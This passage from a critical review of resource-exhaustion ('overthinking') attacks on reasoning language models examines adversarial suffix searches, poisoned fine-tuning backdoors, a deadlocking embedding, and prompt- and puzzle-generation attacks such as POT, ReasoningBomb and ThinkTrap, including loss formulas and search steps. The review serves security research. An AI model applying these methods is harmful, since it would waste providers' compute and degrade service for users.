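The extra length seems to come partly from checking. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, such as a remark that something needed another look. That share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the chain so far instead removed many of these expressions, and the models continued in the more confident style. Chains became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models, and accuracy fell.

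von Recum and colleagues summarise paraphrasing as shortening the chain, but their averages across all nine models show an increase of 15% to 51%, depending on where they made the cut. Both are correct. The other two models wrote chains more than three times as long, which was enough to pull the average up. A single average multiple can hide the fact that the same edit shortens reasoning in most models.

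An attacker who only sends text to a commercial model normally can't rewrite its chain of thought. The closest they can come is to supply material that the model reads before or during its reasoning, such as a web page, and these experiments don't establish that such material would have the same effect. Together with the other observations, the experiments show that chains can grow far beyond what a question needs, and that their length is noisy. To test whether an attacker can steer that length, researchers have to start with a question that has a settled answer, change only the text an attacker could control, and run both versions enough times to separate the effect from chance.

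## Experiments with access to the model's weights or training

A researcher with access to a model's weights can search directly for inputs that lengthen its chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that white-box methods dominate research on attacks against ordinary language models, which leaves commercial systems less well understood.

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, applied the approach to reasoning models. For each maths question, they searched for a ten-token suffix that would make the model reason for longer without losing accuracy. The question itself stays the same, so any consistent difference in reasoning length must come from the suffix.

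### A long response to aim for

The search needs an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. Si and colleagues first sampled several responses from the model and kept the longest, but these were often too short. Asking the model to think step by step didn't reliably lengthen them. They then set DSPy, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, to maximise response length, using ten GSM8K questions. The resulting prompt asks for an exhaustive treatment of the problem, with counterarguments, hypothetical cases and reflection on the model's own conclusions.

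The target is the model's response to each question under that long prompt, limited to 3,000 tokens. The victim never sees the long prompt, so the attacker wants ten tokens that produce a similarly long response when added to the question alone.

### Scoring a suffix

The search tries to lower the loss, a number that Si and colleagues build from three terms. Here x is the question, x′ is the suffix, y is the target response and |y| is its length in tokens. The target's token at position t is y_t, the target's tokens before it are y_<t, and p is the probability the model assigns.

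The matching term rewards a suffix that makes the target more likely. Most words in a long response are easy to predict from the words just before them, whatever the question was. Si and colleagues therefore count only the tokens that depend on the question, which they find by comparing the model's predictions with and without it:

s_t = log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p(y_t | y_<t)

A high score means that the model needed the question to predict the token. A number taken from the word problem would be a typical case. The 1% of tokens with the highest scores get a weight m_t of 1 and the rest get 0, so at most 30 tokens of a 3,000-token target count:

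L_match = −(1/|y|) Σ_t m_t · log p(y_t | x, x′, y_<t)

The paper prints the score with its two parts reversed. As printed, it would pick the tokens that the question makes less likely. This contradicts the paper's description, so it is probably a mistake.

The branching term raises the odds of words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Si and colleagues didn't write the list by hand. They took the five tokens that appeared most often in the first two positions of sentences in the long responses. With T as that set:

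L_branch = −(1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_{v∈T} log p(y_t = v | x, x′, y_<t)

The stopping term lowers the odds of two special tokens. One ends the reasoning (EOT) and the other ends the whole response (EOS). The formula adds up their probabilities at every position because nobody knows in advance where the model will try to stop:

L_stop = (1/|y|) Σ_t [ p(y_t = EOT | x, x′, y_<t) + p(y_t = EOS | x, x′, y_<t) ]

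The total loss is L_match + 50 · L_branch + L_stop.

### Searching over ten tokens

Ordinary optimisation changes numbers in small steps, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed gradually. To search for tokens, Si and colleagues use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to get past models' safety training.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, written e(w) for a token w. The gradient, ∇L, describes how the loss would respond to a small change in that list. If the search replaces the suffix token x_i with w, the predicted change in loss is

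∇L · (e(w) − e(x_i))

The search uses this estimate to pick 64 promising replacements, runs the model to measure the actual loss of each, and keeps the best one. It repeats this for 1,000 steps per question.

If the search scores 64 candidates per step against a full-length target, the model has to process up to 192 million tokens for one question. Scoring existing text takes much less computation per token than generating new text, but the finished suffix added only about 1,340 reasoning tokens per use on the Llama model. The attacker would have to send the same question more than 100,000 times before the victim had generated as many extra tokens as the search processed. This matters less if one suffix works on many questions, but Si and colleagues tuned and tested their suffixes on the same 50 questions per dataset. A third party who plants text on a web page usually won't know what the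 user will ask.

### Length, time and energy

The experiments used two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, one based on Llama with 8 billion parameters and one based on Qwen with 7 billion. The questions came from GSM8K and ORCA, two sets of school maths problems. The table gives averages under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. Energy is in joules.

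| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Seconds | Energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 266 → 160 | 22.2 → 54.9 | 4,712 → 12,827 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama, ORCA | 344 → 1,575 | 259 → 167 | 14.7 → 47.2 | 2,789 → 9,929 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 310 → 193 | 11.9 → 42.4 | 2,535 → 8,188 | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen, ORCA | 379 → 1,459 | 248 → 166 | 15.6 → 39.6 | 2,910 → 9,155 | 86% → 88% |

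On GSM8K the amplification factor is 3.3 for Llama and 9.1 for Qwen. Qwen's is higher mostly because its chain was much shorter before the attack. All four averages under attack fall between 1,459 and 1,914 tokens. The factor overstates the increase in computation, because the visible answer got shorter as the reasoning got longer. Qwen's total output and running time on GSM8K both grew 3.6-fold, and its energy use grew 3.2-fold. Llama used about 2.3 watt-hours more energy per question.

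Ten random tokens didn't have this effect, leaving Llama at 496 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and Qwen at 167, both slightly fewer than with the unaltered question. CatAttack, which adds an irrelevant remark to the question, raised the counts to 668 and 237. The gains also held up when the model chose its tokens partly at random, with factors of 3.0 and 8.4 on GSM8K. The timings from those runs are less trustworthy because Qwen's time per question rose ninefold while its output rose only 3.5-fold, so something other than length must have slowed it down.

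Si and colleagues also tested the loss with terms removed, again with Llama on GSM8K. The matching term alone gave 1,100 reasoning tokens. Adding the branching term gave 1,169, adding the stopping term instead gave 1,447, and all three together gave 1,914. These results are hard to reconcile with the weights printed in the paper. Five words have to share the probability at each position, so the branching term can't fall below about 8, or 400 after weighting. The stopping term can't exceed 1, so it should barely affect the search, yet removing it shortened the reasoning by 745 tokens. The code may scale the terms differently from the paper.

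In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that long targets are a weakness in attacks like this one, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length and one unexpected token can make the model depart from the response the search was optimizing for. Their attack targets only a short expression of doubt at the start of the response. Two further terms in the objective keep the model attending to that opening when it later writes words like "wait", and keep its next-token predictions uncertain. Their maximum result on GSM8K was a response 31.5 times as long as normal. Their stated goal is to lengthen the response, with no condition on the answer.

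### Why accuracy rose

Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70% to 92%, or from 35 to 46 correct answers out of 50, so at least 11 final answers changed. Si and colleagues describe the attack as preserving the model's usefulness, which is fair because accuracy improved, but it doesn't meet the condition that answers stay the same.

Their explanation is that more reasoning helps the model solve the problem. Accuracy did tend to rise with length, from 84% to 92%, as they added terms to the loss. But length can't be the whole explanation. The attack produced 1,695 reasoning tokens and 80% accuracy when they took the target from the bare question, without the optimised prompt. The matching term alone, with the optimised prompt's target, produced 1,100 tokens and 84% accuracy.

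The target may contribute to the results, because it is a worked response to the question being tested. The search looks for ten tokens that make the most question-specific parts of that response more likely, so the suffix could contain clues to the solution. Checking this would require tuning a suffix on one question and trying it on another, which these experiments did not do.

Some of the change is also noise. Ten random tokens raised Llama's accuracy from 70% to 76%. Qwen got three more questions right on GSM8K, and Llama got one fewer right on ORCA. Si and colleagues used another language model to extract the final number from each response, and shorter answers may have made that easier. Llama's 22-point gain is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it is the only large gain in the table.

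### Trying the suffixes on other models

Si and colleagues then tested the GSM8K suffixes on four larger models that they had not used in the search. They accessed o1-mini and o3-mini through OpenAI's API, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B through Baidu's. The table gives average reasoning tokens, with the amplification factor in brackets.

| Model | Unaltered question | Suffix tuned on Llama | Suffix tuned on Qwen |
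|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 204 | 428 (2.1) | 591 (2.9) |
| o3-mini | 247 | 446 (1.8) | 645 (2.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,071 | 997 (0.9) | 1,295 (1.2) |
| QwQ-32B | 1,912 | 1,761 (0.9) | 2,489 (1.3) |

Accuracy changed by at most four points. Si and colleagues call the transfer strong, which overstates it. The Llama suffixes slightly shortened the reasoning of two of the four models, and a factor of 1.2 is close to the 15% gap that Moon found between two supposedly identical settings.

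Si and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how a model splits text into tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ share a tokeniser with Qwen and responded better to its suffixes. But o1-mini and o3-mini don't use Qwen's tokeniser, and the Qwen suffixes lengthened their reasoning proportionally far more. A simpler possibility is that a string of odd tokens after a sum may itself lengthen these models' reasoning. Si and colleagues report no results for random suffixes on the four larger models, so the table can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of gibberish.

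### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, instead of searching for a prompt that works. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, used this approach to lengthen a model's ordinary output. They submitted ten training examples, one of them poisoned, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar. When asked to repeat a word, the resulting version of GPT-4o ran to its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with about 500 before.

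In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) put the extra text in the reasoning. Their trigger is an ordinary word added to the question once or twice. They asked another model to extend correct solutions with one redundant check for each time the trigger appeared, then fine-tuned five reasoning models on 200 such examples and 100 clean ones. Adding the trigger once made the reasoning two to four times as long as in models fine-tuned on clean examples, and adding it twice made the reasoning three to five times as long. Accuracy usually rose.

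The comparison overstates the attack's effect because fine-tuning on short solutions had already shortened the models' normal reasoning. The fine-tuned 7B DeepSeek model wrote about 130 tokens on GSM8K questions without the trigger and 458 with two trigger words. Si and colleagues recorded 479 tokens from the unmodified model on their own sample of the same dataset. The trigger therefore did little more than restore the original length, which would also explain much of the gain in accuracy.

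*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a polite but oddly worded request to check the reasoning as its trigger. In the poisoned training examples, a very long passage that adds no logical steps comes before the correct solution. Another language model drafts versions of that passage, scores them for fluency and relevance, and improves on the best. The trigger made reasoning 7 to 18 times as long as normal on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. The abstract says final answers stay consistent, which is roughly true of the 14B and 32B models, but the results table lists accuracy changes of −82% and −86% on GSM8K for two smaller ones. The 2025 preprint of *BadThink* also claimed the first backdoor of this type, although *BadReasoner* had appeared four months earlier.

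A backdoor adds a new behaviour to a model, whereas a manipulated prompt exploits an existing one, so results on backdoored models can't show that an untampered model has the weakness. The attacker also has to get somebody to run the altered model, instead of finding the right words for a prompt. *CODE* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, calls such tampering infeasible in commercial deployments. That is reasonable for a model that a provider trains and hosts itself, but less convincing for a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a public site.

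### A switch that ordinary text can't reach

The clearest evidence that an input can control when reasoning stops comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They trained a single embedding, not limited to the embeddings of real tokens, to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each sentence of reasoning. With that embedding in front of the question, the Llama model hit the 4,000-token limit on all 50 GSM8K questions tested. Without it, the model hit the limit on 2% of them and averaged 921 tokens. The attack can't go unnoticed because it leaves no room for a final answer.

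Someone who types into a chat window can send only tokens from the model's vocabulary. When the researchers replaced their trained embedding with that of the nearest real token, the effect vanished. They tried adding noise during training to make the embedding more tolerant of small changes, and converting it back to real tokens at regular intervals, but neither worked. They finally replaced the model's embedding for a rarely used token with the trained one, which turned the attack into another backdoor. This version made four models reach the limit on every question from three sets of maths problems.

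GCG avoids the conversion problem because it only tries real tokens, but its effects are smaller and it still needs the weights. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to tune suffixes on another model and hope they transfer, and the most recent evidence on GCG suffixes is discouraging. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes tuned to make a small Qwen model obey planted instructions. Of the suffixes that worked on that model, roughly a fifth to a third also worked on larger Qwen models, but fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study measured obedience, not reasoning tokens, and a suffix that fails to make a model obey might still make it reason for longer. An outsider can test that without gradients by sending candidate wordings to the model and comparing the token counts.

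## Experiments that search for wording to add to a prompt

An attacker without access to a model's weights can't try every possible wording, so the search needs a good way to propose candidates. In *POT* ("Prompt-Only OverThinking"), Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose them. The attack keeps the user's question and adds a short phrase that encourages the target model to reason longer.

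The assumed attacker can alter what a user types, for example through a malicious browser extension or a compromised website that suggests prompts. The user still expects an answer to the original question, so the attack must not change that answer. The scenario is a little contrived, because someone who controls a browser extension could do much worse than waste tokens. But a subscriber could also use the phrases to run up a provider's costs.

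### How POT proposes and scores a phrase

A language model first writes 50 seed phrases. Some are requests to examine the problem from several angles, and others are hints that the question has more than one reading. Another language model then merges a phrase with the question. It can put the phrase before the question, work it into a clause or place it inside a paragraph, as long as the result reads naturally.

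If x is the original question and u is the merged prompt, the score is

S(u) = α · R(u) / R(x) + β · 1[answer to u = answer to x]

R is the number of reasoning tokens that a scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, writes for each prompt. The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The first part is the amplification factor on the scoring model, and the second is a bonus for keeping the answer the same. The weights α and β set how much each part counts.

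This rule rewards keeping the same answer but doesn't require it. If both weights were 1, a phrase that made the chain five times as long and changed the answer would score 5, while one that made it 3.5 times as long and kept the answer would score 4.5. A large enough β would prevent this, but Li, Huang and colleagues' list of settings doesn't include the weights they used.

GPT-4o acts as the optimiser. It receives an instruction containing the 30 best seeds and their scores, and writes up to 30 new phrases. DeepSeek-R1 scores the new phrases. From the 40 best phrases, old and new, a diversity filter picks the 30 that differ most from one another, and these go into the next instruction. The search runs for 50 rounds.

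Without the filter, the optimiser might spend every round rewording one successful phrase. The filter represents each phrase g as a list of numbers, T(g), and picks the set of 30 with the largest total distance between pairs:

Σ (1 − cos(T(g_i), T(g_j)))

The cosine is close to 1 when two phrases have similar meanings, so similar pairs add almost nothing to the total. Li, Huang and colleagues say that T(g) averages the optimiser's internal states for the words of the phrase. But they also say that the optimiser is GPT-4o, and OpenAI doesn't give customers access to its internal states, so they presumably used another model for this step.

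The search takes less computation than the gradient method of Si and colleagues. Fifty rounds of 30 phrases make 1,500 candidates, so if DeepSeek-R1 writes 3,000 tokens for each, the search takes about 4.5 million tokens. The finished phrases added 5,266 reasoning tokens per question in one of the tests below, so after about 850 uses the victim would have generated as many extra tokens as the search took. The equivalent figure for the ten-token suffixes was more than 100,000 uses. This estimate assumes that the search tries each phrase on a single question, and it leaves out the optimiser and the merging step. The attacker has to run the merging step again for every new question.

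### What POT did to three commercial models

Li, Huang and colleagues tested the phrases on three sets of maths questions of increasing difficulty: school-level word problems from MathQA, competition problems from MATH-500, and AIME 2024. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens. The "step by step" column is their simplest baseline, a plain request to work through the problem in steps.

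| Model | Questions | No attack | Step by step | POT | POT factor | Accuracy, no attack → POT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | MathQA | 712 | 1,298 | 5,978 | 8.3 | 95% → 90% |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 6,272 | 7,326 | 19,306 | 3.1 | 96% → 93% |
| o1 | MATH-500 | 1,723 | 2,433 | 11,209 | 6.5 | 98% → 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MathQA | 877 | 1,668 | 6,878 | 7.8 | 97% → 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 5,766 | 6,304 | 15,634 | 2.7 | 94% → 92% |
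| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MATH-500 | 1,903 | 3,112 | 13,611 | 7.1 | 96% → 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MathQA | 861 | 1,134 | 5,219 | 6.1 | 94.7% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2024 | 4,667 | 5,234 | 12,819 | 2.6 | 94% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 1,633 | 2,106 | 9,477 | 5.8 | 94% → 92% |

The attack lengthened the chains by the smallest factor on AIME, where they were already long. But on o1 it added the most tokens on AIME, about 13,000 per question compared with 5,266 on MathQA. Unlike a decoy problem, a phrase that makes the model go over the user's own question again adds more tokens when that question is long and difficult.

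The step-by-step request lengthened reasoning by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9, so the search found much stronger wording than the most obvious request. But that request is a weak baseline. The 50 seed phrases would have been a fairer one, because a language model wrote them before any optimisation and they already ask for exhaustive treatment. Li, Huang and colleagues give no results for the seeds alone, so we can't tell how much of the factor of 8.3 came from the 50 rounds of search.

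They also report a hit rate, the share of questions on which the chain became more than 1.2 times as long. POT's hit rate was between 81% and 90%, and the step-by-step request's was between 43% and 60%. Chance can produce many hits at this threshold. With the spread assumed in the earlier invented example, a second run on the same unaltered prompt would be more than 1.2 times as long as the first about 40% of the time. POT's rate is far above that, but the step-by-step rate may be mostly due to chance.

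Li, Huang and colleagues also ran several versions of the decoy attack by Kumar and colleagues. These averaged up to 6.9 times the normal length on MathQA, but their hit rates were only 40% to 57% across all the tests. One version averaged 5.7 times the normal length on o1 with a hit rate of 50%. If the misses stayed at about normal length, the hits would have been around ten times as long. Li, Huang and colleagues also show cases where the model noticed the decoy and ignored it, which fits this pattern. They were testing a competitor's method, so the comparison isn't neutral.

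### Whether POT keeps the answer

POT is designed to preserve the answer, and it comes fairly close. Accuracy fell by two to five points in all nine tests. The step-by-step request lowered accuracy by at least as much as POT in every test, although it added far fewer tokens, so the loss probably doesn't come from the extra reasoning. Merging any extra words into a question may lower accuracy slightly, or the unattacked runs may have scored slightly high by chance.

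The score used during the search checks whether the two answers match, but the results report only accuracy, which doesn't measure how many answers changed. When o1's accuracy on MathQA fell from 95% to 90%, at least 5% of its answers must have changed. As many as 15% could have changed, because some wrong answers may have become right while some right answers became wrong. Running the unaltered questions twice would have shown how many answers change without an attack.

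The AIME 2024 set has 30 problems, so accuracies such as 92% and 94% don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. They could be averages over repeated runs, but Li, Huang and colleagues don't say how many runs they made.

### Whether the phrases transfer

In a separate test on MathQA, Li, Huang and colleagues selected phrases using DeepSeek-R1 and then sent them to the other models. The amplification factor was 5.1 on DeepSeek-R1, 6.0 on o1, 5.7 on Claude and 3.7 on Gemini, so the phrases also worked on models that were not used to select them.

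It's harder to explain why these factors are lower than those in the main table, which were 8.3, 7.8 and 6.1 on the same dataset. As described, both experiments used DeepSeek-R1 to score the phrases, so both should have measured transfer. A poorer match between phrase and model can't be the whole reason, because one of the decoy attacks uses a handwritten template and its factor on o1 also dropped, from 5.7 to 2.8. Something else must have differed between the experiments, perhaps the sample of questions.

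The factor of 5.1 on DeepSeek-R1 may also be partly due to the selection effect described earlier. With the same invented spread, the best of 1,500 useless phrases would appear to lengthen the chain about fivefold on its one run, though keeping 30 phrases instead of one weakens the effect. The results on the other three models avoid this problem if the search never used those models for scoring, so they are better evidence that wording alone can lengthen a chain several times over.

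### A fixed sentence that causes wrong answers

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) appeared in March 2025, five months before POT. Its method, CatAttack, adds a short, irrelevant sentence to the end of a maths problem, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. The same sentence goes on every problem, so an attacker doesn't need to know the question in advance. Rajeev and colleagues were looking for sentences that make models answer wrongly, and longer responses were a side effect.

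According to the technology site The Decoder, GPT-4o proposed the sentences and DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, answered the altered problems. A third model judged the answers, and the researchers then tried the most damaging sentences on stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The error rate roughly tripled. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* quotes the researchers as saying that, even when the answer was still right, the response was at least twice as long in 16% of cases or more.

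That last figure needs a baseline before it can count as evidence of an overthinking attack. With the invented spread used above, the second of two runs on an unaltered prompt would be at least twice as long as the first about 16% of the time. The match is a coincidence, since the real spread for these models may be narrower or wider, but the calculation shows that chance alone could produce a figure of this size.

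Other groups' tests of CatAttack suggest a small effect on length. The counts from Si and colleagues, cited earlier, give amplification factors of 1.2 and 1.4 on two small models. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 4,628 tokens across ten models but didn't run the same problems without the added sentence, so their result gives no amplification factor. CatAttack is better evidence that irrelevant text can change an answer than that it can lengthen a chain of thought.

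### Training a model to write puzzles

In ReasoningBomb, an attack from Liu and colleagues, a trained language model (the generator) writes the entire prompt, a short puzzle, instead of adding wording to a user's question. The attack doesn't try to preserve an answer, and the puzzle may not have one, because the generator's instructions allow unsolvable puzzles.

The generator starts out as Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. Liu and colleagues first taught it to keep its puzzles short. They collected 100 puzzles for each of three length limits (128, 256 and 512 tokens), using another model to shorten or lengthen those that didn't fit. They then trained a separate generator on each set.

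The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. In each of 150 rounds, the generator writes eight puzzles from the same instruction. Training favours the puzzles that score above the average of their group. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the text readable. The reward for a puzzle p is

R(p) = r_len(p) + r_div(p)

The first part, r_len, rises with the predicted length of the reasoning the puzzle causes. The second, r_div, is 1 minus the puzzle's average similarity to the other seven in its group. A puzzle over the length limit gets a reward of zero.

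Without the second part, the generator produced almost the same puzzle every time, with an average similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical). Adding it lowered the average to 0.54. A provider could more easily recognise an attack that repeats one puzzle, or reuse stored results from processing it.

The predicted length comes from the small predictor described earlier. To train the predictor, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write about 1,000 puzzles and gave them to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each puzzle, they recorded that model's internal state and the length of its chain of thought.

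The predictor is rough, but it was accurate enough to improve the generator. Given two new puzzles, it picked the one with the longer chain 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well on a different model, Qwen3-32B. The test left out the puzzles whose chains reached the 16,384-token limit, which are the ones an attacker would most want to identify.

### Whether ReasoningBomb needs access to its target

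Training needs the weights of a reasoning model, but not the target's. The attacker runs the 32-billion-parameter model locally and gets all the internal states and measured chains of thought from it. The target receives nothing until the attacker sends it the finished puzzles. Any confusion about this probably arises because Liu and colleagues call the local model a "white-box victim" when they explain the predictor, while their threat model gives the attacker only black-box access to the real target.

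ReasoningBomb is therefore a transfer attack, like the suffixes that Si and colleagues tuned on small models and then tried on o1-mini. POT is more like ReasoningBomb than Liu and colleagues suggest. It gets its scores from DeepSeek-R1, which also stands in for the commercial targets, although Liu and colleagues criticise POT for relying on slow responses from the victim. Their experiments didn't include POT, so there is no direct comparison.

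### What the trained generator added

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, two of which were not reasoning models, and ran each prompt three times. The table gives the average number of output tokens, counting both reasoning and answer, for five of the models and for all ten. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. The "untrained" row is for puzzles that Qwen3-8B wrote from the same instruction without training, and the "trained" row is for puzzles from the generator with the 256-token limit.

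| Prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 791 | 1,394 | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| AIME 2024 | 18,136 | 12,662 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| Untrained puzzles | 15,721 | 14,469 | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 | 13,904 |
| Trained puzzles | 21,538 | 24,024 | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues report that their trained puzzles drew 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries, but this holds only if two very different sets of benign queries are averaged together. The puzzles drew about 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA questions, which averaged 1,158, and 4.4 times as many as SimpleBench puzzles, which averaged 4,267. Neither ratio is an amplification factor in the sense used here, because the trained puzzles have no unaltered version to compare against. They drew less than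 1.6 times as many tokens as AIME problems, which anyone can copy from a website.

Training produced an average gain of 35%, but the gain varied widely between models. It was largest, at 66%, on Qwen3-32B, which is from the same family as the generator and the base of the local model. It was 36% on Gemini, 21% on Claude and 6% on GPT-5, the last of which is well within the variation between runs. To avoid burdening commercial services, Liu and colleagues tested those three models on only 15 of the 150 puzzles, so even the larger gains are uncertain. Most of the effect on the commercial models came from simply asking a small model for a hard puzzle.

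The three generators also provide a test of the claim that the shortest prompts cost a provider the most. Puzzles averaging 59 tokens led to 17,096 output tokens, those averaging 180 led to 18,759, and those averaging 375 led to 17,570. The middle length produced the most output, though the differences are small.

Output limits affect these averages. Liu and colleagues stopped the open-weight models at 32,768 tokens, and one of them, Nemotron 3 Nano, averaged 32,530 on the shortest puzzles. Nearly every response must have reached the limit, and the chains might have been much longer without it.

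On Claude, only 6,933 of the 24,701 tokens counted as reasoning. If that count is right, nearly three-quarters of the output was visible to the user, so the puzzles would not work for a third party who wanted to go unnoticed.

### Searching over twenty tokens

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for short strings of tokens instead of readable puzzles. Like ReasoningBomb, it produces a complete prompt. The search maximises only the length of the output, so it isn't designed to preserve an answer.

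Si and colleagues could use gradients to decide which token to change, but an outsider can't calculate them. Changing tokens at random is inefficient because a one-token change can have an unpredictable effect. Li, Wang and colleagues instead search over a list of just 20 numbers, z, and convert it into a prompt. They multiply z by a fixed table of random numbers, A, to get one embedding for each of the prompt's 20 tokens:

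E = A · z

For each position, they then find the real token with the closest embedding. They can't see the target's embeddings, so they use a public model's and rely on different models having similar embeddings. The result is ordinary text that they can send to any API. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, searching over the full embeddings would involve 81,920 values instead of 20.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of candidate lists from a bell-shaped distribution, converts each to a prompt and records the length of the target model's response. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates that produced the longest responses, reshapes it to match their spread and draws the next batch from it.

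The single trained embedding described earlier stopped working when converted to real tokens. ThinkTrap avoids this problem by converting every candidate to tokens before measuring it, so a candidate that works only as an embedding never gets a good score.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each search a budget of between 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens. The largest budget costs $1 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at their listed price of $10 per million output tokens. They compared ThinkTrap with open-ended hard questions, the same questions with a request for a longer answer, and two methods that repeatedly change words. ThinkTrap drew the longest responses on seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.2, on which one of the word-changing methods did better when the budget was small.

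The evolutionary algorithm probably doesn't learn much on such small budgets. Responses are capped at 4,096 tokens, so a budget of 100,000 tokens covers as few as 24 full-length responses, or 200 responses of 500 tokens. From those trials, the algorithm has to estimate a shape with 210 values. Some of its success may come from trying many odd strings and keeping the one that produces the longest response. None of the four rival methods samples random strings on the same budget, which would test this.

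Li, Wang and colleagues report response lengths as a share of the 4,096-token limit, so their results also can't distinguish a response that would have ended at 4,200 tokens from one that would never have ended. Their experiments therefore can't establish the "infinite thinking" in the paper's subtitle. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a proven maximum and note that most studies in the field only find inputs that require a lot of computation. The same is true of all the searches in this section.

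It's also unclear whether ThinkTrap lengthens reasoning in particular, because its score counts all output tokens and it worked on Llama 3.2, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought. Some of its successes may be closer to what Zhang and colleagues call unbounded drift, in which the text stops following any task. The score doesn't reward readable prompts either, though Liu and colleagues call the method stealthy. A string of tokens chosen only for its effect on length is little use to an attacker who wants a user to ask an ordinary question and get a normal answer.

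## Experiments that rewrite the question

An attacker can also change the question. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, while harsher methods put parts of the question into code or break its logic.

### Paraphrase alone

Paraphrasing a question could be a very good overthinking attack because it adds no puzzle or odd string for a filter to find and keeps the correct answer the same. But nobody seems to have tested paraphrase alone as an attack, or counted reasoning tokens across many rewordings of one question. POT rewords the question only while merging an extra phrase into it, and defenders use paraphrase to disrupt attack text.

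In the nearest experiment, reported in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), models continued from their own earlier reasoning, either as first written or in a paraphrase of about the same length. Across 65 pairs, the later reasoning was a median of 0.7% longer after a paraphrase (95% interval −8.2% to +9.7%), and it was shorter in 31 of them. The paraphrases weren't harmless, since successful runs fell from 68 out of 69 to 59. von Recum and colleagues saw much larger changes in length when they paraphrased chains of thought, probably because their paraphrases removed expressions of doubt.

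A median near zero can hide a few wordings that lengthen the reasoning a lot, and an attacker would look for those. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) tested a small wording change within the reasoning itself, in three small models. Replacing an opening "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" made the remaining reasoning 9% to 24% shorter, while accuracy changed by about three points at most. Rewording a question might change how often a model opens with each word, but that is a guess.

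Studies of reworded questions usually measure accuracy. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 problems in six emotional tones, keeping the quantities the same, and tested eighteen models. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, but plain paraphrases caused no such fall. This is weak evidence that an attacker could reword a question in neutral language without changing the model's answer.

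Other rewrites have larger effects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, rewrote 1,064 maths, logic and programming problems and tested eight models. Some rewrites went beyond paraphrase, for example by listing intermediate goals or turning a story into symbols. The models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of the original problems. The range rose to between 80.0% and 86.4% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved the original or any of its rewrites. Free paraphrases and repeated attempts at the original raised the share much less.

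That study is also a good model for checking that a rewrite preserves the meaning. Its rules require a rewrite to keep the facts, constraints, goal and answer format, and forbid it from including part of the solution. The researchers screened rewrites with automatic rules, then with another language model, and then had people check a sample. Two annotators agreed on 95% of 240 rewrites. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a simpler check, which rejects a paraphrase unless it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. This catches a lost number but misses a change from "more than" to "less than".

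A test of paraphrase as an attack would also need many rewordings of each question and several runs of each one. Let σ_w be the spread in typical length between wordings and σ_r the spread between runs of the same wording, both on a logarithmic scale. If each wording runs n times, the spread of the averages is

√(σ_w² + σ_r²/n)

The earlier invented example corresponds to σ_r = 0.5. Even if wording made no difference, averages over ten runs would have a spread of 0.16, and the best of 20 wordings would appear to produce a chain of thought about 1.3 times as long as a typical wording does. The researchers would have to rerun that wording, preferably on other models too, before calling it an attack.

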